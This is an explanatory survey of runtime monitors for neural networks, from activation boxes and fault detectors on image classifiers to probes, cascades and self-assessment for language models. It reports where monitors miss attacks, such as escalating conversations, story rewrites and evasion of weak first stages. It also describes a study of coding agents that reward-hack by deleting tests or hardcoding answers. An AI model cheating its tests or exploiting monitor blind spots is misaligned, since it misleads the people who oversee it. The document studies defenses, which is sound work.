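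The researchers tested the boxes on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing, small photographs (the CIFAR-10 dataset) and traffic signs, using two small networks from the 2018 work. They trained each network on some of the classes and used the others as unfamiliar inputs. The paper shows detection and false alarm rates only in bar charts, without exact numbers. Checking an image took less than a millisecond. In one variant, the researchers also added the test images of the known classes to the record. This eliminated false alarms, because the monitor never rejects an image it was built from. More usefully, although the added images made the boxes larger, the boxes often still caught nearly as many images of new classes. This suggests that more training data would reduce false alarms without greatly reducing detection.

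Henzinger and colleagues concede that the monitor misses any unfamiliar image whose activations fall inside a box. They suggest running another kind of detector in parallel, but when they combined the boxes with a threshold on the softmax probability, they found no combination that performed better. Tighter shapes did not help much either. Octagons, which also limit the relation between each pair of neurons, did worse when monitoring one layer than boxes did when monitoring four, and took 121 seconds instead of 2.

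*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) has since tested boxes on much larger frozen networks: ResNet-50 and two image transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T. Its monitor, BBAS, gives a score instead of a yes or no. One version counts the values outside the box and another adds up how far outside they are, so (0.35, 1.3) would get a count of 1 or a distance of 0.2. BBAS takes the score from the best-fitting box of each class and averages these scores, giving more weight to classes with a higher predicted probability. In convolutional layers, it records three numbers per channel: the lowest value, the highest value and the share of positions with a positive value.

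The table shows how many familiar images each method wrongly flagged when set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones. The base network was a ResNet-50 trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

| Method | False positive rate, very different images | False positive rate, similar images |
|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | 51% | 66% |
| Distance to the nearest stored activations | 34% | 71% |
| Boxes (BBAS, count version) | 22% | 66% |
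| SCALE, which rescales activations | 17% | 60% |

For images very different from the training data, such as close-ups of textures, the boxes raised fewer than half as many false alarms as the softmax threshold. For new classes that resemble the training classes, they had no advantage at this setting and flagged two thirds of normal images, which makes them of little use as a monitor. The boxes did better on the transformers, where their AUROC for these similar classes was 0.82 on ViT-B/16 and 0.83 on Swin-T, compared with 0.80 and 0.79 for the best of the other methods.

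Yahiaoui and colleagues also found that which layers work best depends on the kind of unfamiliar image. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, they first used only the second-to-last layer, then added summaries from three earlier layers of each block. This raised the AUROC for very different images from 0.83 to 0.90 but lowered it for similar images from 0.80 to 0.77. Early layers respond to edges, colours and textures, which hardly differ between similar classes.

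### Gaussian intervals

A single odd training image can stretch a box far beyond the other values. The Gaussian monitor limits this effect by storing the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each neuron's values for each class. Its normal range is μ − 2σ to μ + 2σ, which covers about 95% of the values if they follow a bell curve. For the three training images above, the ranges are [0.1, 0.5] and [0.8, 1.2], so (0.35, 1.3) still has one value outside. With a thousand such images, one stray value of 5 in the second neuron would stretch the box to 5 but raise the upper end of the Gaussian range only from 1.2 to about 1.33.

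Even a normal image rarely has every neuron in range. If 40 independent neurons each had a 95% chance of being in range, all 40 would be in range only 13% of the time. The monitor therefore counts the neurons in range and raises an alarm if there are too few.

*Runtime Monitoring for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Object Detection Neural Networks* (Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues, 2022) adapts the method to PolyYolo, a network that finds objects in street scenes. One image can contain dozens of objects from different classes, so the monitor uses a single range per neuron for all images. An image's score is the share of neurons out of range. The monitor compares this score with those of 100 other normal images and raises an alarm if no more than 5% of them scored at least as high.

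Depending on the layer, the monitor flagged 3 or 6 of 100 normal pictures, and all 200 pictures from two other driving datasets. It did much worse with mild artificial noise, flagging only 7 or 9 of 100 pictures, although this noise caused PolyYolo to miss many objects. With twice the noise variance, it flagged 91 or 92. Hashemi and colleagues consider the mild noise less critical because PolyYolo still found the large objects. But the result shows that detecting unfamiliar pictures can be very different from detecting wrong outputs. One of the other datasets, KITTI, also comes from a car driving through a German city, and the experiment did not test whether PolyYolo made mistakes on those pictures. The monitor may have raised 100 alarms about correct outputs there, while it missed most of the mildly noisy pictures, on which PolyYolo did overlook objects.

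The 2024 paper combines Gaussian ranges with boxes by sorting each class's activations into clusters and computing separate ranges for each cluster. To test directly for wrong outputs, Hashemi and colleagues set the threshold so that 10% of correctly classified images would trigger the alarm, then measured how many errors on familiar images the monitor caught.

On CIFAR-10, the combined monitor caught 21.7% of the errors, and the earlier Gaussian monitor caught 10.8%. Flagging images at random would have caught 10%, so the earlier monitor barely beat chance and the combined one did about twice as well as chance. On traffic signs, the combined monitor caught 49.9% and the earlier one caught 41.1%. A multivariate Gaussian monitor, which also records how neurons vary together, did better than the combined monitor on CIFAR-10, catching 24.2% without clusters, but adding three clusters lowered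 this to 16.2%. Both base networks were small, with ten and five main layers, and the researchers list testing on more datasets and using several layers as future work.

### Quantile markers for hardware and input faults

In *A Low-cost Strategic Monitoring Approach for Scalable and Interpretable Error Detection*, Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2023) wanted to detect silent data corruption from either the camera (noise, blur or low contrast) or memory (a single flipped bit).

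A poor image shifts many activations slightly, while a harmful bit flip typically changes a few enormously. For example, in the usual 32-bit format, flipping the highest exponent bit of 0.5 turns it into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. To capture both effects, the monitor adds up the values in each channel of a layer and summarizes the sums with 11 markers: the lowest sum, the highest, and every tenth percentile between them. A poor image moves many of these markers a little, and a bit flip pushes the highest one far out of range.

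Before deployment, the researchers recorded the range of each marker on fault-free images. In use, the monitor converts each marker to a number between 0 and 1, where values above 0.5 mean the marker is outside its recorded range. A decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no tests on these numbers, then decides whether there is a fault and what kind it is. An engineer can read the tests to see why an alarm went off.

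Geissler and colleagues tested the monitor on three object detectors (Yolo v3, SSD and RetinaNet) and two image classifiers (ResNet-50 and AlexNet). They counted a fault only if it changed the classifier's answer or increased the number of missed or falsely reported objects. With all the markers from every convolutional layer, the monitor had a precision (the share of alarms that are correct) of 96% to 98% and a recall of 98% to 99%. Most markers were redundant. On RetinaNet, two markers from two layers were enough for a precision of about 96% and a recall of 98%. A monitor generally needs one marker near the end of the network to catch memory faults in the last layers.

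These reduced monitors added 0.3% to 1.6% to the running time of the object detectors. The overhead was 10.7% on ResNet-50 and 53.8% on AlexNet, where the base network does far less computation.

The precision figures depend heavily on the test data, in which faulty cases outnumbered fault-free ones by about 2 to 1. Faults should be much rarer in a working car. If one image in 1,000 is faulty, a monitor that catches 98% of faults and wrongly flags 2% of fault-free images raises about 20 false alarms for every correct one. Geissler and colleagues also report that the monitor's most common error was to flag noise that was absent or harmless. On ResNet-50, only 75.8% of its noise alarms were correct. It was most likely to miss memory faults, with a worst-case recall of 90.6%.

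### Comparing the layers with the final answer

SelfChecker looks for disagreement between a network's layers and its output. *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (2021) introduced it to check predictions, raise an alarm if a prediction seems wrong, and offer an alternative. In *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks for Anomalies and Adversaries in Deployment*, Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues extend it to SelfChecker++, which uses the same alarm mechanism.

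For every layer and class, the program fits a density function to the training activations. This is a smooth function that is high where many training images lie. For a new image, the program finds the class with the highest density at each layer. If at least half of the selected layers indicate a class other than the network's answer, it prepares an alarm. For example, if the network's answer is 1 and the four selected layers indicate 6, 6, 1 and 6, three of the four differ from the answer, so the program prepares an alarm. It then determines which class the layers indicate overall and cancels the alarm if that class is the network's answer.

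The choice of layers affects how many errors the monitor catches. On pictures of clothing, a monitor using every layer of the 16-layer network VGG-16 caught 33% of the errors. Using the best subset of layers for each class caught 51%, but raised false alarms from 2.5% to 3.5% (both before the second check). The program finds these subsets by trying every combination of layers on validation data. Sixteen layers have 65,535 combinations, but 50 layers have more than 10¹⁵, so a network as deep as ResNet-50 would need a different search.

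Xiao and colleagues tested SelfChecker++ on three networks with 8 to 20 layers and four datasets of small images: digits, clothing, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On average, it caught 63.1% of the wrong answers and flagged 5.77% of the correct ones. The smallest network's results on CIFAR-100 distort these averages. That network classified only 44% of the images correctly, and the monitor caught 92% of its errors but also flagged 48% of its correct answers. Across the other eleven combinations of network and dataset, the monitor caught an average of 60% of the errors, ranging from 42% to 84%, and flagged an average of 1.9% of the correct answers.

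The researchers concede that the method is less effective on networks with few layers. The original SelfChecker took an average of 35 milliseconds per image for these networks, and Xiao and colleagues write that it must become faster for self-driving cars.

The newest attempt to predict errors from internal layers gives weak evidence. Arunan took activations from five points in a frozen ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and trained a monitor on their frequency patterns and simple statistics. Three training runs that differed only in their random starting values gave AUROCs of 0.91, 0.50 (no better than guessing) and 0.96. Arunan reports 0.505 for the softmax probability on the same task. That is suspiciously low, because classifiers are usually less confident when they are wrong, so there may be a problem with the test. Removing one of the frequency features that had motivated the method raised the first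 run's score from 0.91 to 0.96.

### Detecting deliberate attacks

Adversarial images are a separate case from plainly unfamiliar images and ordinary mistakes. In 2017, Metzen and colleagues trained a detector on examples of attacked images, so it is unclear how well such a detector handles a new attack. SelfChecker++ needs no such examples for its alarm. In tests with four attack programs, it caught about 70% of the attacked images and flagged about 4% of the correctly classified ones.

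*Pulling Back the Curtain* (Mizrahi, Lapid and Sipper, 2025) also avoids attacked images in training. Its system, U-CAN, attaches small trainable heads to 12 to 16 intermediate layers of a frozen classifier. Each head reduces a layer's activations to a short vector and scales it to length one, so every image becomes a point on a sphere. Training moves images of the same class close together and pushes different classes apart by a fixed angle. This is meant to make a small change in the input cause a visible shift away from the class centre. An existing detector uses the points from the most useful heads to decide whether to raise an alarm. One such detector compares each new point with its nearest neighbours among stored harmless images.

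They tested U-CAN on ResNet-50, VGG-16 and the transformer ViT-B/16, with CIFAR-10, pictures of 45 kinds of mammals and six ImageNet classes. They used four attacks and measured the F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R). When the attacks could change each pixel by up to 16 steps out of 255, the average scores were:

| Detector | FGSM | PGD | C&W | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
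| Nearest neighbours on the raw activations | 77.8 | 87.7 | 80.9 | 78.1 |
| Nearest neighbours on the U-CAN heads | 83.0 | 93.3 | 85.8 | 83.2 |
| Feature squeezing | 85.8 | 85.9 | 64.8 | 62.5 |

FGSM alters the image in a single step, and the other attacks refine it over many steps. Feature squeezing simplifies the image, for example by reducing the number of colours, and checks whether the classifier's answer changes. It doesn't read activations. Feature squeezing beat U-CAN with nearest neighbours on FGSM but did far worse on the last two attacks. The heads improved a second existing detector even more, raising its score for PGD from 78.8 to 95.5.

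If half of the test images are attacked, a detector that flags every image gets an F1 score of 66.7, so a score of 83 is less impressive than it seems. Mizrahi and colleagues also chose the threshold with the best F1 score separately for each combination of attack, network and dataset. An operator couldn't do this without knowing which attack to expect, so performance in use would probably be lower. They also acknowledge that training is slow. The heads have relatively few weights, but the researchers trained them for up to 1,500 passes through the data, compared with 250 for the classifiers.

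## Monitors for language models

A language model produces a separate set of activations for every token, so its monitor has to combine thousands or even millions of vectors into one decision.

### From one score per token to one score per text

In a transformer, each token has a vector called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. A probe on layer 20 receives this vector as it is at that layer. The simplest probe multiplies each number in token j's vector, xⱼ, by a learned weight and adds up the products. The sum, w·xⱼ, is the token's score, and a high score indicates harm.

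The probe then has to aggregate the scores of all n tokens. Kramár and colleagues compare several ways of doing this. Without the constant that a probe usually adds, three basic versions are:

mean: m = (1/n) Σⱼ w·xⱼ

attention: m = Σⱼ exp(q·xⱼ)(v·xⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(q·xⱼ)

maximum: m = maxⱼ v·xⱼ

The attention probe learns two vectors, v and q. The vector v gives each token a score, and q determines how much that score counts. These probes often have several pairs of q and v, called heads, and add up their results. The Gemini versions also pass each xⱼ through a small neural network first.

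Averaging can hide a harmful passage. Suppose a text contains 20 harmful tokens that score 6 each, while all its other tokens score −2. For the attention probe, let q·xⱼ be 5 for the harmful tokens and 0 for the rest, so each harmful token gets about 148 times the weight of a harmless one. The monitor raises an alarm if the final score is above 0.

| Aggregation | 40 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 1,000,000 tokens |
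|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.0 | −1.84 | −1.9998 |
| Attention | 5.9 | 4.0 | −1.98 |
| Maximum | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Highest mean of 10 successive tokens | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The mean reveals the passage only in the shortest text. Attention still works at 1,000 tokens, but at a million the harmless tokens outweigh the harmful ones because there are so many more of them. The maximum detects the passage at any length, but a single harmless token that happens to score 6 also sets off the alarm. If this happens once in 100,000 tokens, a harmless text of a million tokens will contain about ten such tokens. Averaging over ten successive tokens before taking the maximum is a compromise. One stray 6 among nine scores of −2 gives a mean of only −1.2, while a harmful passage of ten tokens or more still gets its full score.

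### Long prompts

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, ran into this problem with probes for requests about biological weapons. They trained the probes on about 70,000 prompts, half of them harmful. The mean probe did worse than the smallest separate classifier they tested, which used about 0.6% as much computation as the main model. They then kept the trained weights and changed only the aggregation, to an exponential moving average:

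eₜ = 0.5 sₜ + 0.5 eₜ₋₁

Here sₜ is the score of token t, and the final score is the highest value that e reaches. With this change, the probe's performance fell between that of classifiers using 2% and 9% of the main model's computation.

Kramár and colleagues tested probes on much longer prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They placed short requests for help with cyberattacks before, after or between the contents of software repositories, which produced prompts close to the model's limit of about a million tokens. They made harmless long prompts in a similar way. They trained all but the last probe in the table only on shorter texts.

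| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Escalating conversations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% |
| Linear, moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% |
| MultiMax | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% | 30.5% |
| Rolling attention | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% |

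MultiMax takes the maximum for each head and adds the results. Rolling attention, which the researchers selected for further experiments, computes an attention-weighted average in every window of ten tokens and takes the highest. As in the worked example, mean and attention probes miss a short attack in a long prompt, while maximum-based probes find it but raise more false alarms. Rolling attention's short window gives a workable balance between missed attacks and false alarms.

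The moving average also caught most attacks, but half its value comes from the latest token, so a few odd tokens can push it over the threshold. It flagged 75% of the harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

Rolling attention performs almost as well as the attention probe trained on long prompts and avoids the 22-fold increase in training compute, but it solves only the problem of long prompts. It still missed about a quarter of the conversations that began innocently and escalated into an attack, and 42% of the attacks that another Gemini model had rewritten as part of a story.

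### Finding where the harm begins

A monitor that runs while the model is writing should keep its score low until something harmful appears. This is hard to learn if the label covers the whole exchange. Suppose two replies have the same harmless opening, and only one later turns harmful. An ordinary loss would push the probe towards a probability of 0.5 throughout the opening, because the same words appear once with each label.

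*Constitutional Classifiers++* handles this with a weighted loss. The training program first averages the probe's scores over the last 16 tokens, which gives a smoothed score z̄ₜ at each position. It then gives the error at that position the weight

exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₖ exp(z̄ₖ/τ)

where τ is a constant, set to 1, and the sum runs over all positions in the exchange. For two positions with smoothed scores of −3 and 3, the weights are about 0.2% and 99.8%. A harmless opening with low scores therefore contributes almost nothing, even if the exchange as a whole has a harmful label. A confident alarm in a harmless exchange contributes a great deal. This suits live monitoring, where one false alarm can cut off the rest of a good answer. In a comparison on recorded attacks, the smoothing and the weighting each improved the probe, and the two together worked best.

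Alfano and colleagues used finer labels for the Iris Cyber Probe, their probe on Beam. Each label applies to a chunk that covers one request, action or explanation. The language-model judge works through a fixed set of policy questions, follows both branches when an answer is uncertain, and labels the chunk only if all the outcomes it can reach agree. When Beam refuses a harmful request, the judge labels the request harmful and the refusal harmless, so the probe can learn to lower its score again.

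They also trained the same kind of probe with one label per conversation. Training on chunk labels worked better for locating harm in all three matched comparisons, while training on conversation labels worked better for detecting whether a conversation contained any harm. The choice of labels should therefore depend on what happens after an alarm, since interrupting individual replies requires precise locations but selecting conversations for later review may not.

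Iris also has a more flexible memory than the moving average. It uses a small recurrent network, a minGRU, whose basic update is

cₜ = (1 − gₜ)cₜ₋₁ + gₜuₜ

Here cₜ is the memory after token t, and uₜ is new content computed from that token's activations. The gate gₜ is also computed from the current token and has a separate value between 0 and 1 for each number in the memory. If every gate value were fixed at 0.5, the update would be the moving average again. Because the values can change with each token, the probe can keep evidence of a malicious request through many unremarkable tokens, or overwrite it at once. With 10,000 labelled chunks, the recurrent probe did about as well as one that scored each token separately. The recurrent probe improved more with additional data than the per-token probe did, and its accuracy was still rising at about a million chunks.

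### Comparison with monitors that read the text

The main alternative to a probe is a second language model that reads the conversation. Kramár and colleagues prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect cyberattack requests and compared it with their probes. They weighted errors as they did when setting thresholds, counting a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as much as a missed attack. Flash had a weighted error of 2.04%, the rolling attention probe 2.64%, and the smaller Flash-Lite 3.71%. The probe cost less than one ten-thousandth as much to run as the language models.

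Flash and the probe have similar totals but different weaknesses. Flash missed 14% of the escalating conversations and 21% of the attacks rewritten as stories, about half as many as the probe missed. The probe did better on attacks disguised with known jailbreaks (prompting tricks for getting around a model's safeguards), missing 2.4% compared with Flash's 8.7%.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* evaluates the linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4 using about 7,000 recorded exchanges in which testers had tried to obtain information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. When the probe's threshold was set to flag 0.1% of a collection of user chats, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. The probe did nearly as well as a separate classifier made from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 and better than one about a third as large, but it flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

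The probe consistently did worse when it read fewer layers, whereas the laser-scanner monitors gained little or nothing from extra layers. A purely linear probe may need the extra layers more because it can't transform the activations itself.

Iris had the largest advantage over a text monitor. At the 5% setting described earlier, where it flagged 5.44% of the harmless test conversations, it detected 93.1% of the harmful test chunks. Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model instructed to score each chunk, detected 72.7%.

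Part of Iris's advantage over Kimi K3 probably comes from specialised training. Alfano and colleagues trained Iris, a probe, on more than a million chunks labelled by the same procedure that supplied the correct answers for the test, while Kimi K3 classified the text with only a prompt. A text classifier trained on the same labels might have done much better than Kimi K3.

The text classifiers were better at judging isolated requests when few false alarms were allowed. The researchers tested this on 1,000 harmful requests about known attack techniques and 750 harmless security questions. Iris had the highest AUROC over all thresholds, 0.962, but all three text classifiers did better where the false positive rate is below 10%, the range that matters most in practice. The table shows the results at a stricter setting, which flagged at most about 1% of harmless validation conversations.

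| Monitor | Harmful requests detected | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Iris | 67.6% | 2.00% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 62.2% | 0.27% |
| Kimi K3 | 57.6% | 0.13% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 52.7% | 0.13% |

Iris flagged 15 of the 750 harmless requests, and Kimi K3 flagged one. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, Iris would raise about 30 false alarms for every correct one at these rates, and Kimi K3 would raise about two, although Kimi K3's rate is very uncertain because it is based on a single false alarm. On the harmless coding sessions, Iris flagged 0.56% at the looser setting, and the text classifiers flagged between 0% and 0.09%. This comparison is less direct because the text classifiers scored whole sessions with separate thresholds.

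The researchers also replayed successful attacks that Gray Swan's automated attacker had found against Beam. Iris reduced the share of attempts that succeeded without an alarm from 8.27% to 0.56%. It still missed at least one successful attack for 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours, down from 77 before monitoring. The attacker had received no feedback from Iris, and an attacker that could see Iris's alarms might find more attacks that evade it.

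### Cascades

A cascade combines a cheap probe with a more expensive classifier. The probe scores all traffic and passes only some of it on. If the probe costs c₁, the classifier costs c₂, and a share f of the traffic reaches the classifier, the average cost is

c = c₁ + f·c₂

Cunningham and colleagues assume, for illustration, that a probe uses 0.1% as much computation as the main model and a large classifier uses 25%. If 5.5% of the traffic goes to the classifier, the monitors together use 0.1% + 0.055 × 25%, or about 1.5%, as much computation as the main model.

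For Gemini, Kramár and colleagues combine a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash in a cascade that uses two thresholds. The cascade accepts prompts that the probe scores below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to Flash. When it sent about 8% of prompts to Flash, its error was lower than that of either Flash or the probe alone. Sending more eventually raised the error. A cascade at about a fiftieth of Flash's cost already had a lower error than Flash. The uncertainty ranges overlap for most of these settings, though, so the saving is much clearer than the gain in accuracy.

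Anthropic's system uses one threshold to decide which exchanges need a second look. A classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5 examines every exchange above it, and the final score is

0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe's score still adds useful information. When the researchers ranked recorded attacks by score, the probe's ranking matched the classifier's less closely than the rankings of two separate classifiers matched each other, so the probe and the classifier were less likely to make the same mistakes.

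*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports a month-long trial of this system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, from December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. The system used about 40 times less computation than a classifier that checked every exchange, and about 8 times less than an earlier cascade with a small language model as its first stage. The earlier cascade flagged slightly less traffic, 0.036%.

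Testers then spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts to break the system. They found one attack that got it to answer more than five of the eight target questions in substantial detail, and none that got it to answer all eight. This is the lowest rate of serious failures among the systems in the paper, but one failure is too few for a firm ranking. The same number of attempts would have produced about 1.7 failures at the earlier cascade's rate and about 3.7 at the rate of the original system, which had no cascade. The reduction in computation is much better established than the improvement in security. By January 2026, both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had deployed cascades that start with a probe, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026*.

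A cascade misses any attack that the probe scores as safe, because the larger classifier never receives it. If the probe forwards 95% of attacks and the classifier catches 90% of those, the system catches 85.5%. Cunningham and colleagues warn that attackers may search for prompts that evade only the weaker first stage. Kramár and colleagues concede that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

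### Asking the model about its own conversation

Another way to reuse the base network's computation is to ask it a question after it finishes its answer. A language model keeps intermediate results for earlier tokens in a KV cache, so it doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation for each new token. A question added at the end can use the same cache.

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic has Claude check its own conversations for misuse. After each reply, the system adds a short instruction to assess the conversation. Claude then states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, with a one-sentence reason. At a false positive rate of 1%, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful,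 and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with another model, so they don't count harm that both models miss.

According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), the assessment takes about ten output tokens, adds less than 2% to the computation, and stays hidden from the user and out of the rest of the conversation. The report's results depended heavily on model size. At the same false positive rate, the smallest of four models caught about 16% of violations and the largest caught 96%. When the researchers removed all examples of cyberattacks or fraud from the training data, the model still caught nearly as many cases of the missing type. A probe trained on a fixed set of labels has less general knowledge to draw on.

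Self-assessment, however, involves changing the base network rather than leaving it frozen. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic first trained Claude on assessments written by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and then used reinforcement learning that rewarded correct format and judgements. In the first stage, the loss covered only the assessment and not the ordinary reply, but the same weights produce both, so training the assessment can also affect the reply.

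Cunningham and colleagues retrained a copy of a language model's last layer as a classifier and left the original layer in place. The copy reused the main model's computation from all earlier layers and performed about as well as a separate classifier that required 25% as much computation as the main model. They estimated that the copy itself required roughly 4%, an illustrative figure because the model's true size is confidential.

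Another objection is that a prompt that persuades the model to help may also persuade it that the conversation was harmless (O'Shei, 2026, *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*). A separate classifier may understand less of the context, but an attacker who fools the model has not necessarily fooled the classifier.

In tests, self-assessment worked poorly for blocking attacks live. 凤凰网 reports that blocking flagged conversations immediately reduced attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%. According to the article, a live block shows attackers which message triggered it, so they can rephrase and try again. Anthropic instead collects the flags in the background, groups them by organisation each night and sends suspicious accounts to its safety team. Zhang and colleagues write that since June the method has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified.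 Self-assessment is therefore a useful addition to a live probe but does not replace it.

### Activations saved during generation or recomputed afterwards

A monitor can also read the activations while the model generates its answer, or run the finished answer through the model again. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, compared these options for detecting reward hacking, which in their setting means that a coding agent tries to cheat on its tests, for example by deleting a failing test or writing the expected answers directly into the program.

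They collected 173,561 attempts by Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to solve programming problems, using prompts that permitted such shortcuts. They then computed each monitor's AUROC for ranking dishonest attempts above honest ones on the same problem, and averaged it over 239 test problems.

| Monitor | AUROC | Extra time | Extra tokens to process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple features of the final files | 0.985 | 1.2 ms | 0 |
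| Saved activations | 0.987 | 3.2 ms | 0 |
| Saved activations and file features | 0.997 | 8.4 ms | 0 |
| Activations after a question about honesty | 0.993 | 30.8 ms | 459 |
| Activations recomputed from the final files | 0.998 | 31.6 ms | 432 |
| Written verdict from Qwen3-8B | 0.785 | 35.7 ms | 1,140 |

Recomputed activations did better than saved activations alone. Adding simple file features to the saved activations narrowed the gap to 0.001, which is within the margin of error, and took about a quarter of the time that recomputing did. The file features were already very effective without any activations. They worked best when the agent could edit the tests, because tampering leaves visible traces. When it couldn't, the file features scored 0.973 and the saved activations scored 0.997.

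In this experiment, the second run processed the first part of the conversation followed by the final files, instead of the whole exchange. The recomputed activations probably did better because the completed files contain clearer evidence than the process of writing them. Storage doesn't change the activations, since a frozen network that processes exactly the same tokens again computes the same activations apart from small rounding differences. In practice, using saved activations takes less computation and allows an earlier warning.

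That warning can come before the agent finishes. With 75% of the final turn complete, the monitor on saved activations had an AUROC of 0.949, compared with 0.902 for a monitor that interrupted the agent at the same point to ask the honesty question. Very early in the turn, asking the question worked slightly better than monitoring saved activations when the agent could edit the tests. Jiang and colleagues measured these points as shares of the finished turn, not relative to the first dishonest step, so they did not establish that the warning would arrive in time to prevent that step.

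The results on the honesty question also show that activations can reveal more than the model's written answer. The program inserted the question and the answer "Yes", then read the activations at the last token. This worked far better than asking the untrained model for a written verdict.

The definition of a positive example mattered even more than the source of the activations. A cheating attempt can fail, for instance if the agent deletes one test but another still catches the error. Training the saved-activation monitor only on successful cheating gave an AUROC of 0.650 for detecting attempts on problems with editable tests. Training it on all cheating attempts raised the AUROC to 0.981.

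Good results in one setting may not carry over to another. Without prompts that permitted cheating, only 0.9% of 4,000 sampled attempts contained shortcuts, so the tests give little evidence of how many false alarms a normal coding service would face. On a different programming benchmark, the AUROC of the best saved-activation monitor fell to 0.634, while an attention probe that had done slightly worse in the original tests reached 0.917.

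## How large the monitor has to be

A monitor that reads from an intermediate layer needs fewer layers of its own, because the network's earlier layers have already turned the input into useful features. But those features can contain many more numbers than the input, and even the simplest trained monitor needs a weight for each number it reads, so the monitor may also need more weights.

A network's intermediate layers can output many more numbers than its input contains. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. In the usual CIFAR version of the classifier ResNet-18, the first group of layers outputs 64 grids of 32 × 32, or 65,536 numbers, which is 21 times as many. The next three groups output 32,768, 16,384 and 8,192. The network then averages each of the last 512 grids, and only these 512 averages take up less space than the picture. The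 expansion is larger for text, where a single integer identifies each token and a language model of width 5,120 computes 5,120 activations for it at every layer.

### Counting the parameters

A linear probe on d activations has d weights and one bias, so d + 1 parameters. For a layer of width 4,096, that is 4,097 parameters. A probe that reads 32 such layers joined end to end has 32 × 4,096 + 1 = 131,073 parameters. Adding a hidden layer of h neurons to a probe raises the count to (d + 2)h + 1, or roughly d times h. A box monitor stores 2d bounds per box.

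For ResNet-18, these formulas give:

| What the monitor reads | Numbers read | Linear probe | Hidden layer of 64 neurons | One box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The picture | 3,072 | 3,073 | 196,737 | 6,144 |
| Output of the first group | 65,536 | 65,537 | 4,194,433 | 131,072 |
| Final averages | 512 | 513 | 32,897 | 1,024 |

Every kind of monitor is therefore larger when it reads an early layer than when it reads the picture, unless the program first compresses the activations. Averaging each of the 64 grids from the first group would cut a linear probe there to 65 parameters but would discard all information about position. The quantile markers described earlier are another way to compress a layer.

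The number of boxes also grows with the number of classes. Even with one box per class, a monitor for 1,000 classes on a layer of 2,048 neurons stores about 4.1 million numbers.

### Observer networks: four detectors on one classifier

Sivamani and colleagues attached large monitors to early layers in 2020. They froze a ResNet-18 and trained four "observer networks" to detect adversarial images. Each observer has the same layout as the part of the classifier after the point it reads from, but has its own weights and an extra small layer that turns ten outputs into two, clean or attacked. The classifier has four groups of layers, Res1 to Res4. Observer D1 reads the output of Res1 and has its own Res2, Res3 and Res4. D2 starts one group later and D3 two groups later. D4 reads the final averages and has only the two small layers at the end.

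The sizes follow from the layout. A convolutional layer with 3 × 3 kernels has 9ab weights, where a and b are the numbers of input and output channels. In the standard design, Res4 has one such layer from 256 to 512 channels (1,179,648 weights), three from 512 to 512 (2,359,296 each) and a shortcut connection (131,072), for a total of 8,388,608. The same calculation gives 2,097,152 for Res3 and 524,288 for Res2. The two small layers have 5,130 and 22 parameters.

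| Detector | Numbers read | Parameters | Multiplications per image | C&W attacks caught on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 65,536 | 11.0 million | 403 million | 65.5% |
| D2 | 32,768 | 10.5 million | 268 million | 73.0% |
| D3 | 16,384 | 8.4 million | 134 million | 77.0% |
| D4 | 512 | 5,152 | 5,140 | 80.1% |
| All four | 115,200 | 29.9 million | 805 million | 85.0% |

These counts leave out batch normalisation, a rescaling step with few parameters. The classifier has about 11.2 million parameters, so the four detectors together are 2.7 times as large as it is.

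The table assumes that the first layer has 3 × 3 kernels and a stride of 1 (the kernel moves one pixel at a time), and that the four groups have strides of 1, 2, 2 and 2. This is the layout in the public CIFAR code that the paper cites. The paper's text instead describes a first layer with 7 × 7 kernels and a stride of 2. With that layer, D1 to D3 would receive a quarter as many numbers and do a quarter of the multiplications. Their parameter counts would stay the same, because a convolutional layer uses the same weights at every position.

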